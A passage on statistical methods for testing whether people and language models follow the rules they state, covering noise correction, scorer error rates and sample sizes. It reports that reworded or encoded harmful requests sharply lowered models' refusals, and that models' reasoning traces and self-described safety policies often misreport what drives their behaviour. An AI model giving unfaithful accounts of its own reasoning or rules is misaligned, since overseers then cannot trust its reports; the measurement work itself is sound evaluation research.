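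| 45-minute limit | 3 | 0 | 88% |
| 40-minute limit | 1 | 6 | 84% |
| 45-minute limit, unless the saving exceeds $200 | 1 | 10 | 92% |

Comparing predictions is a better test of agreement than comparing wording, because two differently worded rules can predict the same choices. The tester should report the average over the five statements (88%) and the range. Reporting only the 92% would base the model's score on a rule it stated in only one of five attempts.

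When the rules are too loose to predict every item, the tester can compare their content instead. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark, used a language model to extract rules from government regulations and repeated the extraction five times. Two other models counted a rule as preserved only if its scope and key conditions were kept, and on average 98.6% of rules were preserved. A model describing its own policy has no source text to work from, so its rules could agree much less from one repetition to the next.

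The form of the question can also change the stated rule. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in moral dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value and about 0.7 when it could also answer "equal" or "depends". The model's choices in the dilemmas were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the stated rankings. Forcing an answer had apparently made the model state preferences it barely held.

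### How an audit of safety policies recorded the rules

Mittal's audit of self-stated safety policies gave consistency scores of 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.294 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.545 for GPT-4.1 and 0.800 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked each model five questions, including when it would comply and whether phrasing made a difference. Mittal asked three times at temperature 0 and kept the longest reply.

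Three runs at temperature 0 often produce nearly identical replies, so they are a poor measure of how much a policy varies. Choosing the longest reply also favours policies with exceptions, because listing exceptions takes more words than stating that there are none. o4-mini sometimes replied only that it couldn't share its policy, and such a short reply would be kept only if the other runs produced nothing longer.

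DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the policies into four types. Under an Absolute policy, the model refuses everything in the category. Under a Conditional policy, it complies in specified circumstances, and under an Adaptive policy, its response also depends on how the user frames the request. Mittal excluded the fourth type, Opaque policies, from the score because they were too vague to test.

These labels seem to have greatly affected the scores. The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, which has ten original requests per category and 20 rewordings of each. Under all three testable policy types, the model is expected to refuse the originals. But Mittal dropped items with no clear prediction under the policy, which appears to have removed nearly all the rewordings for Adaptive policies. GPT-4.1 had 32 Adaptive categories with an average score of 0.636. That score implies about 116 violations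 on the 320 original requests, or about 2,450 if the rewordings are included. The audit reports about 113 violations of the kind that applies to Adaptive policies, which is close to the figure for the originals alone.

The models refused reworded requests much less often, so leaving out the rewordings raises the score. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and 23% of the rewordings. If every request had counted in every category, its score would have been roughly 0.25, compared with 0.21 for Llama and 0.16 for DeepSeek. Most of GPT-4.1's lead over those two models therefore seems to come from how its policies were classified. Making allowances for framing is reasonable when a policy says that framing matters, but misspelling a request or translating it into French hardly changes its framing.

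Mittal checked DeepSeek-V3.1's classification of the policies by having GPT-4o repeat it. The two judges agreed on 156 of the 180 policies. They agreed on 43 of 45 for each model except o4-mini, for which they agreed on only 27. For 13 of o4-mini's policies, GPT-4o chose Opaque where DeepSeek-V3.1 had chosen Absolute. If GPT-4o was right, o4-mini's score of 0.800 is based on fewer than half of the categories. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the audited models, although it is one of the four. GPT-4o agreed closely with DeepSeek-V3.1 about DeepSeek's own policies, which suggests that having the model judge itself did little harm.

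### What a majority vote removes and hides

Mittal also sent each test request three times at temperature 0 and used the majority label. If a model gives its less common answer with probability q, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³.

This is 2.8% when q is 10%, so voting removes most occasional flips, but it is 35% when q is 40%.

Voting also hides the disagreement rate. A request that the model refuses two times out of three gets the same label as one it always refuses, and a reader who sees only majority labels can't apply the true-and-error formulas. Sampling at temperature 0 hides more of the variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. The label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to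 24% at temperature 1.

### Why refusals fell when the wording changed

Rewording lowered refusal rates by 44 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 52 for DeepSeek, 37 for Llama and 19 for o4-mini. Sampling noise can't explain drops this large. If noise is equally likely to flip a label in either direction, it pulls a refusal rate towards 50%, so it could not take GPT-4.1 from 67% to 23%. It could in principle take o4-mini from 94% to 75%, but only by reversing about 22% of the model's majority labels on the rewordings and none on the originals.

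Some of the fall is probably a real response to the new wording. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert's endorsement, raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 points. But averaged over all 20 kinds of rewording, compliance rose by only about 17 points for GPT-4o and 9 for Llama-3-70B. The audit's drops are far larger, though the comparison is rough because both are older models from the same families as two of the audited models.

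Scoring may account for part of the difference. Four of the rewordings put the request into a code, such as Morse, and many models reply with nonsense. Xie and colleagues count nonsense as a refusal because it doesn't help the user. Mittal's first-stage classifier searches for 48 refusal phrases and labels a substantial reply without any of them as compliance. If it labeled the reply to every coded request as compliance, that alone could lower the average refusal rate on rewordings by up to 20 points. The classifier might also miss a refusal written in Tamil.

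Keyword matching is a weak way to detect refusals. When Xie and colleagues compared a simple version with human labels, kappa was 0.37, against 0.84 for their best language-model judge. Mittal improves on simple matching by sending replies that mix refusal phrases with other content to a second judge, but replies without a refusal phrase are never sent. Mittal's audit can also overstate refusals, because it recorded a refusal by the model when Microsoft's Azure service blocked a request before it reached the model.

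### Three scorers, three faithfulness rates

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three scorers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces from a hint test in a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026). In each trace, an open model had switched to the hinted answer. A trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint.

| Scorer | Method | Faithful traces |
|---|---|---|
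| Patterns | Searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Uses the patterns, then a vote by three language models on traces the patterns missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The three models never review a trace that a pattern has matched, so any false match stays in the results and the pipeline can't score lower than the patterns alone.

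The disagreements were one-sided. Among 2,034 traces with hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the pipeline alone classified 883 as faithful, while Sonnet alone classified 2 as faithful. Random mistakes by two equally strict scorers would have split about evenly. Kappa for these traces was 0.06.

Young traces the gap to two meanings of "acknowledge". Suppose a model's trace mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the professor and mark the trace as faithful. Sonnet may mark it as unfaithful on the grounds that the trace presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Both readings are defensible, and the study has no human labels to compare them with. The choice also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth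 to third.

Scoring every trace 100 times would not settle this, because repeats average out a scorer's random errors but leave its standard unchanged. Adding traces wouldn't help either, because the 95% confidence intervals are already narrow, at 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet, and more data would only tighten them around different values. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essay marking. Sampling temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores, but barely changed how severe the judge was on average.

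Language-model judges also make random errors. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark. Larsen found that a judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 sets of word-for-word identical answers from one model. If the tester scores each repeat separately, these errors add to D, and the true-and-error formulas treat them as noise.

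Those formulas don't correct for systematic mistakes. Suppose a respondent follows its rule perfectly, but the scorer misreads its answers to 5% of the items as violations every time. V is then 5% and D is 0%, so the estimated true violation share is 5%.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

To remove systematic mistakes, the tester has to know how often the scorer makes them. Let a be the *false-positive rate*, the share of rule-following answers that the scorer marks as violations, and b the *false-negative rate*, the share of violations that it marks as following the rule. The scored violation rate is

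V_scored = a(1 − V) + (1 − b)V = a + V(1 − a − b)

and therefore

V = (V_scored − a) / (1 − a − b).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Suppose the people and the model answer the flat-hunting questions in free text. Their violation rates are still 18% and 12%, and the scorer has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%. The scored rates are then 18.5% and 14%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. The correction recovers the original figures. For the model, (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.12, or 12%. False positives matter most when violations are rare. With the same scorer, a true rate of 2% would appear as 6.5%.

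The tester can estimate a and b by having people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Two people should label each transcript independently. If they often disagree about what counts as a violation, the tester needs a clearer definition before making any correction.

Estimating a and b adds uncertainty. Suppose the scorer marks 14% of 1,000 answers as violations, and the labelled sample contains 100 rule-following answers and 100 violations. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate of 12% has a margin of about ±6 points, compared with ±3 if the tester knew a and b exactly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so labelling about four rule-following answers for every violation would be better.

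Correcting for scorer error and then for noise can remove the scorer's random slips twice, because the slips affect D as well as a and b. One solution is to score each answer several times, use the majority verdict throughout, and estimate a and b for that verdict. This leaves few random slips for either correction to remove.

Like reliabilities, a scorer's error rates may not carry over from one kind of answer to another. Young's study illustrates this if we treat Sonnet's verdicts as correct. The pipeline then missed 50% of the unfaithful traces when the hint was a leaked grading script, but 94% when it was someone's opinion. Its false-positive rate for the grading hints was 10.5%. Using the grading hints' error rates to correct the pipeline's 2.8% violation rate for opinion hints gives an impossible −19%, compared with 46% according to Sonnet's verdicts.

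The same problem arises when a correction applies one set of error rates to two groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after correction with shared error rates, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and the shared correction magnified the resulting bias.

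Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the scorer's two error rates. For Gemma's answers this was only about 0.09, so the division magnified every sampling error. A tester with a scorer this poor needs a better one or human labels for many more answers.

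## Comparing people and models on corrected rates

Any step that treats people and models differently, such as scoring one group's answers more accurately than the other's, can reverse the result of a comparison. The tester therefore has to choose the steps in advance and apply the same ones to both groups.

### The procedure

1. Decide what counts as noise. A respondent may change its answer after an exact repeat, a swap of sides, a paraphrase or a week's delay, and the tester writes down which of these changes to remove.
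2. Choose the smallest difference between the groups that would matter, and work out how many items it takes to detect it.
3. Ask every respondent for its rule in the same words, and turn the rules into predictions before looking at the answers.
4. Give both groups the same items, in the same format and with the same number of repeats. Record the model's version and settings, and the people's payment, time limits and delay between repeats.
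5. Use one scorer for both groups, but estimate its error rates separately on each group's answers.
6. Calculate the apparent violation rate, the disagreement rate, the noise ceiling and the true violation share for each group from that group's own data.
7. Report all four with their intervals, along with the numbers of respondents, items and repeats, and any answers dropped.

The tester has to decide what counts as noise before seeing the results, because that decision can determine which group looks better. Suppose the model's choice on another 10% of pairs depends on which flat comes first. If both repeats use the same order, D is 2% and the true violation share is 11.2%, slightly above the people's 10%. If the tester swaps the flats between repeats and treats the effect of order as noise, D rises to 12%. With V still at 12%, the formulas give a true violation share of 6.4%, well below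 the people's, though the formulas are less reliable when errors are this uneven. Both definitions of noise are defensible, so a tester who has already seen both results could choose the definition that gives the result they prefer.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two safeguards. In a null test, the researchers compare two samples from the same model as if they came from different models, so any difference is a false alarm. They also decide in advance on equivalence bounds, the range within which they will call two results the same. With bounds of ±3 points, a tester could call people and the model equally faithful only if the whole interval for the difference lay inside that range. An interval that merely includes zero doesn't show that the groups are equal, because a very small study would produce one too.

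People's effort also affects the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how much time and what resources human baseline participants had and how the testers motivated them. It also asks them to use the same metrics and analysis for people and models wherever possible. In a faithfulness test, bored participants would slip more often, which would raise their V and make the model look better by comparison.

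### One model is one respondent

A tester can collect 100 answers to a question from 100 people or from one model run 100 times. The people differ in their rules, care and self-knowledge, so the tester can learn something from their average about other people like them. The 100 runs all come from one trained network, so adding runs gives a more precise estimate of what that model does but doesn't show what another model would do.

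*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation from the unit of analysis. When a researcher averages 20 runs per model, each run is an observation, but the unit of analysis is the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

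A conclusion about language models in general needs many models. The four models in Mittal's audit of safety policies had consistency scores from 0.245 to 0.800. Although the audit sent each model thousands of requests, treating the four as a sample of models gives an average of 0.47, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.88. Even that interval is too narrow, because language models aren't independent of one another, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, and OpenAI made two of these four.

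*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* treats the models as the respondents. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times, for a total of 225,000 answers. But with 25 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual significance test. Only one of five traits, verbosity, reached that threshold when models' self-reports were compared with human ratings of their behaviour.

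Repeated samples from one model are also a poor substitute for answers from many people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from cognitive science and found that a model's repeated answers varied little. They instead asked each model to state a distribution over the possible responses, and compared its spread with the spread of people's answers.

### Averaging on one side only

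Suppose a model behaves like the people choosing flats. Its underlying answers conflict with its rule on 10% of pairs, and it slips 10% of the time, so its single answers break the rule 18% of the time, as theirs do. If the tester takes the majority of three answers from the model but only one answer from each person, the model's slip rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and its violation rate from 18% to 12.2%. The model then seems about six percentage points more faithful than the people, although its single answers break the rule just as often.

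In their study of invented words, Chen and colleagues reduced each model's three answers to a majority answer and compared it with each person's single answer. Suppose people and a model favour the same word and each choose it 70% of the time. Two people would agree 58% of the time, but the model's majority answer would agree with a person's 61% of the time, so the model would seem to match people better than they match one another.

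Testers can also favour the human side. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people attempted puzzle-like problems, with 20 attempts at each problem. The researchers thought that much of the variation reflected effort, so they took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores as human performance. If people passed a pass-or-fail problem on 30% of attempts, the human score would be a pass about three times in four. The 80th percentile may describe what an engaged person can do, but the model's score needs to be calculated the same way before the two are compared.

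Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which the result depends on the scoring method. Model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. One answer per question is too few to show which model is better. Averaging enough samples shows that B is certainly better, but taking majority votes over many samples gives both models 100%. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled comparisons between models but notes that it isn't available for tests of people. To compare models with people, the tester should therefore score single answers from both and then correct both scores for noise.

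### Intervals from resampling

The formulas for V, the true violation share and D all use the same answers, so their joint uncertainty is awkward to calculate by hand. The *bootstrap* avoids that calculation by treating the sample as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it.

In each round, the tester draws as many people as took part, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. For each person drawn, the tester draws pairs of flats in the same way from those the person judged. The tester then recalculates every rate. After 10,000 rounds, the interval is the middle 95% of the results. If both groups judged the same pairs, the tester draws the pairs once per round, uses them for both groups, and records the difference between the groups.

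Resampling both people and pairs of flats allows for the chance that other people or other pairs would have given different results. A single model has no respondents to resample, so its interval allows for differences between pairs but not between models.

The tester can also draw repeats within each pair, but with only two repeats this makes the disagreement rate too low. Half the time, the draw picks the same answer twice and so shows no disagreement, which would cut the people's rate from 18% to 9%. With two repeats, the tester should keep both answers together whenever they draw a pair. The interval will still allow for slips, because different pairs contain different slips. Drawing repeats is most useful when the tester cares only about a fixed set of items, such as a published list of safety rules, and has many answers to each. The tester then keeps every item and draws only the repeats.

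*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can predict individual people's beliefs, resampled its 54 participants 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. On one task, the highest upper limit for any model was 72.7, below the lower limit of 80.9 for people. On the other task the intervals overlapped, so the paper claims no difference. It cautions that the human interval differs in kind from the models' because it measures how consistent 13 people were with themselves after 14 days.

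Pooling all the answers gives confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Suppose the model judges 500 pairs 20 times each. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives V a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but the correct figure is 1.4, because the 20 answers to one pair are nearly all the same. Related items cause the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

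### Why 500 pairs can't settle the difference

Suppose the people and the model each judge 500 pairs of flats twice. A report in the recommended form would look like this, with 95% margins in percentage points:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent violation rate (V) | 18% ± 2.8 | 12% ± 2.8 |
| Disagreement rate (D) | 18% ± 3.4 | 2% ± 1.2 |
| Noise ceiling | 82% to 90% | 98% to 99% |
| True violation share (p) | 10% ± 3.1 | 11.2% ± 2.8 |

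To see where the last row's margins come from, we can combine the two formulas into one:

p = ½ − (½ − V) / √(1 − 2D).

For the people, one extra point of V raises p by 1.25 points, and one extra point of D lowers it by 0.63. V and D tend to be too high or too low together, so their errors partly cancel. The standard error of p is 1.6 points for the people and 1.4 for the model, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.4²), or about 2.1 points. The difference of 1.2 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −3.0 to 5.4. The results don't show which group has more real violations, or that the two rates are equal to within 3 points.

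The same data do show that the people's V and D are both higher, V by 6 points with a margin of 4, and D by 16 points with a margin of less than 4.

Miller gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

items per group. The variance here is the sum of the two groups' variances per item, about 0.23. For a difference of 1.2 points, n is about 12,000 pairs of flats, each judged twice by both groups.

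Giving both groups the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed if people and the model tend to break the rule on the same ones. The tester can then analyse the difference between the groups on each pair, which cancels out whatever makes a pair hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the groups, about 6,000 pairs would be enough. With 500, the margin of error would still be ±3 points.

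The margins in the table also assume that the people's 500 answers are independent. If 50 people judged 10 pairs each, someone mistaken about the rule they follow would break their stated rule on several pairs. A correlation of just 0.1 between one person's answers would widen the people's margin for p from 3.1 to 4.3 points.

Comparing many models raises the risk of false alarms. With ten models there are 45 pairwise comparisons, and if all ten were equally faithful, two or three comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every comparison, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

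### More items or more repeats

Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between items + variance between repeats / K) / n

where n is the number of items and K is the number of answers to each. For V, the two parts are 0.058 and 0.090 for the people and 0.096 and 0.010 for the model. A second answer to every pair therefore cuts the people's variance by 30% and the model's by only 5%. New pairs reduce both parts, so when the total number of answers is fixed, they always improve the estimate of V more than repeats do. But without any repeats, the tester can't estimate D or correct V.

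Two answers per pair is a good choice for estimating the true violation share. With 1,000 answers, the people could judge 500 pairs twice, for a standard error of 1.6 points. If they instead judged 250 pairs four times, the standard error would be √(0.10 × 0.90 / 250), or 1.9 points, even if four answers revealed every underlying answer perfectly.

A very consistent respondent needs fewer repeats still. If the model judged 750 pairs and repeated only 250 of them, its standard error would fall from 1.4 to 1.3 points. The same plan would raise the people's standard error from 1.6 to 1.8 points, because so much of their V is noise that D has to be estimated precisely.

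Extra repeats also often add little to reliability. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a statistical model in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Some of the runs are better used to vary the wording and the order of the options.

Repeats are more useful when the tester can't write new items, wants to find the unstable ones, or needs to check whether error rates are even. They also help estimate D, because four answers to one pair allow six comparisons, while four answers spread over two pairs allow only two. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) weighs this benefit against the variation between items to find the best split of a fixed budget. The best number of repeats also depends on the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), some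 measures that compare whole distributions of answers worked best with 40 to 100 responses per item.

### Home renters and fine-tuned models

The psychologist Adam Morris worked on both experiments at the start of this subject that correlated stated weights with revealed ones. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.86 for people, and 0.54 and 0.50 for models that had not been trained to report their weights.

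Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans online for each of three studies. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about, and picked the one they had used most. The researchers combined these reports into one set of stated weights.

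Plunkett and colleagues gave each invented agent, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, a random weight between −100 and 100 on each attribute. They trained the models on 50 of each agent's choices, had them make 50 new ones, and used regression to estimate the revealed weights from the new choices. In ten separate conversations per agent, they showed the model a pair of options and asked it to state its weights instead of choosing.

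| | Morris and colleagues | Plunkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents analysed | 237, 251 and 235 people | Two models, each acting for 100 agents |
| Attributes | 9 | 5 |
| Choices behind each set of revealed weights | 100 | 50 |
| Source of the preferences | The person's own | Random weights, taught by example |
| Reports | One session, just after the choices | Ten, averaged, with no choices in view |
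| Correlation | Within each person, then averaged | Across all 500 weights at once |

To compare the correlations, we need to know how reliable each set of weights is. Morris and colleagues used simulations to check that their method could recover known weights, but left test-retest measurements to future work. For the models, we can use the published figures to put a limit on the effect of noise. GPT-4o's revealed weights correlated at 0.84 with the weights in its training. Random error in the revealed weights could only have lowered that correlation, so their reliability must be at least 0.84², or 0.71. Correcting for this error raises the 0.54 correlation to at most 0.64.

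Correcting for noise would raise GPT-4o's correlation to 0.80, the lower of the two figures for homes, only if the reliability of its averaged reports were as low as about 0.65. Any two of the ten reports would then correlate at about 0.15, which is hard to believe at a temperature of 0. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap, and correcting the people's correlation as well would widen it.

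Averaging the reports favoured the models. If a single report had a reliability of 0.60, an average of ten would have a reliability of 0.94, and single reports would have correlated with the revealed weights at 0.43 instead of 0.54. People gave their reports in one session, so any temporary error remained in their reports.

About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, and they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Morris and colleagues report that without these participants, the averages in the three studies fell to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The models rarely had such an easy task, because the agents' weights were spread evenly over a wide range. Five attributes are also too few to calculate a useful correlation for each agent, since a true correlation of 0.80 could come out anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. It therefore makes sense to pool the agents, but a pooled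 correlation isn't the same measure as an average of individual ones.

People and models could also draw on different outside knowledge. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for guessing the weights accurately. The strangers' correlations averaged only 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. In the first home study, an outsider could reach about 0.63 from the choices and general knowledge of what people like. The models had no such help, since their choices were out of view and the original versions, without the training on agents' choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when asked for the same weights. Although GPT-4o's 0.54 is lower than a stranger's 0.63, it may therefore be better evidence of self-knowledge than the stranger's score would be of knowing someone else.

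Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest human correlation, which they give as about 0.80, is similar to the 0.74 and 0.75 that the models reached after training on accurate reports. But the models were trained on correct answers for 50 other agents, whereas the people had no practice or feedback. On preferences that the researchers hadn't taught them, the models scored 0.46 and 0.40 before this training and 0.71 and 0.70 after.

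To find out whether people or models know their own weights better, a tester would have to show both the same nine-attribute homes, ask each for 100 choices and one report, and then ask for a second report to measure the report's reliability. For both groups, the tester would also have to calculate the correlation in the same way and include outside observers.

### Should variability count against a respondent?

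The corrected rate excuses slips, though not everyone agrees that it should. The argument for excusing them is that random error carries no information about self-knowledge. A renter who clicks the wrong flat by accident may still know their own rule. Raising a model's temperature can multiply its violations without changing the network, and it would be odd to conclude that the model knows itself less well. Raw rates can also make a respondent who reports their rule accurately look less faithful than one who doesn't. Someone who claims a 45-minute limit but uses a 40-minute one and never slips might break the stated rule on 5% of pairs, while someone who really uses 45 minutes but slips on 10% of pairs would look twice as unfaithful.

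The case against the correction starts from the respondent's wording. "I always take the cheaper flat unless its commute exceeds 45 minutes" is a claim about frequency, and it is false if the respondent follows the rule only nine times in ten, when it could have said "usually". A respondent whose answers vary near 45 minutes has also described an approximate limit as an exact one, and the correction removes the evidence of that.

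Chatbot users receive a single answer to each question, so they can't take a majority vote, and a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not it was a slip. If a model says it always refuses a certain request but complies 2% of the time, a tester who counted only its usual answer would record perfect faithfulness, yet someone who sends the request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

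Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims, so the tester should choose the rate that matches the question:

| Question | Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will a single answer break the rule? | V | 18% | 12% |
| How often does the underlying answer break it? | p | 10% | 11.2% |
| How often do two answers to one item differ? | D | 18% | 2% |
| On how many items was "always" false within two tries? | Items with at least one violation | 27% | 13% |

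The model does better on three of the four. The tester should excuse slips when the question is whether the stated rule describes the respondent's policy. If the rule is a promise to users, and especially if it is a safety rule, the tester should count slips and measure them at the settings users get.

Testers can also ask each respondent to estimate how often it will follow its rule. If the people estimate "nine times in ten" and follow it 82% of the time, they have overstated their reliability by 8 percentage points. If the model's estimate is "always" and it follows the rule 88% of the time, it has overstated its reliability by 12 points, even though it breaks the rule less often than the people do.
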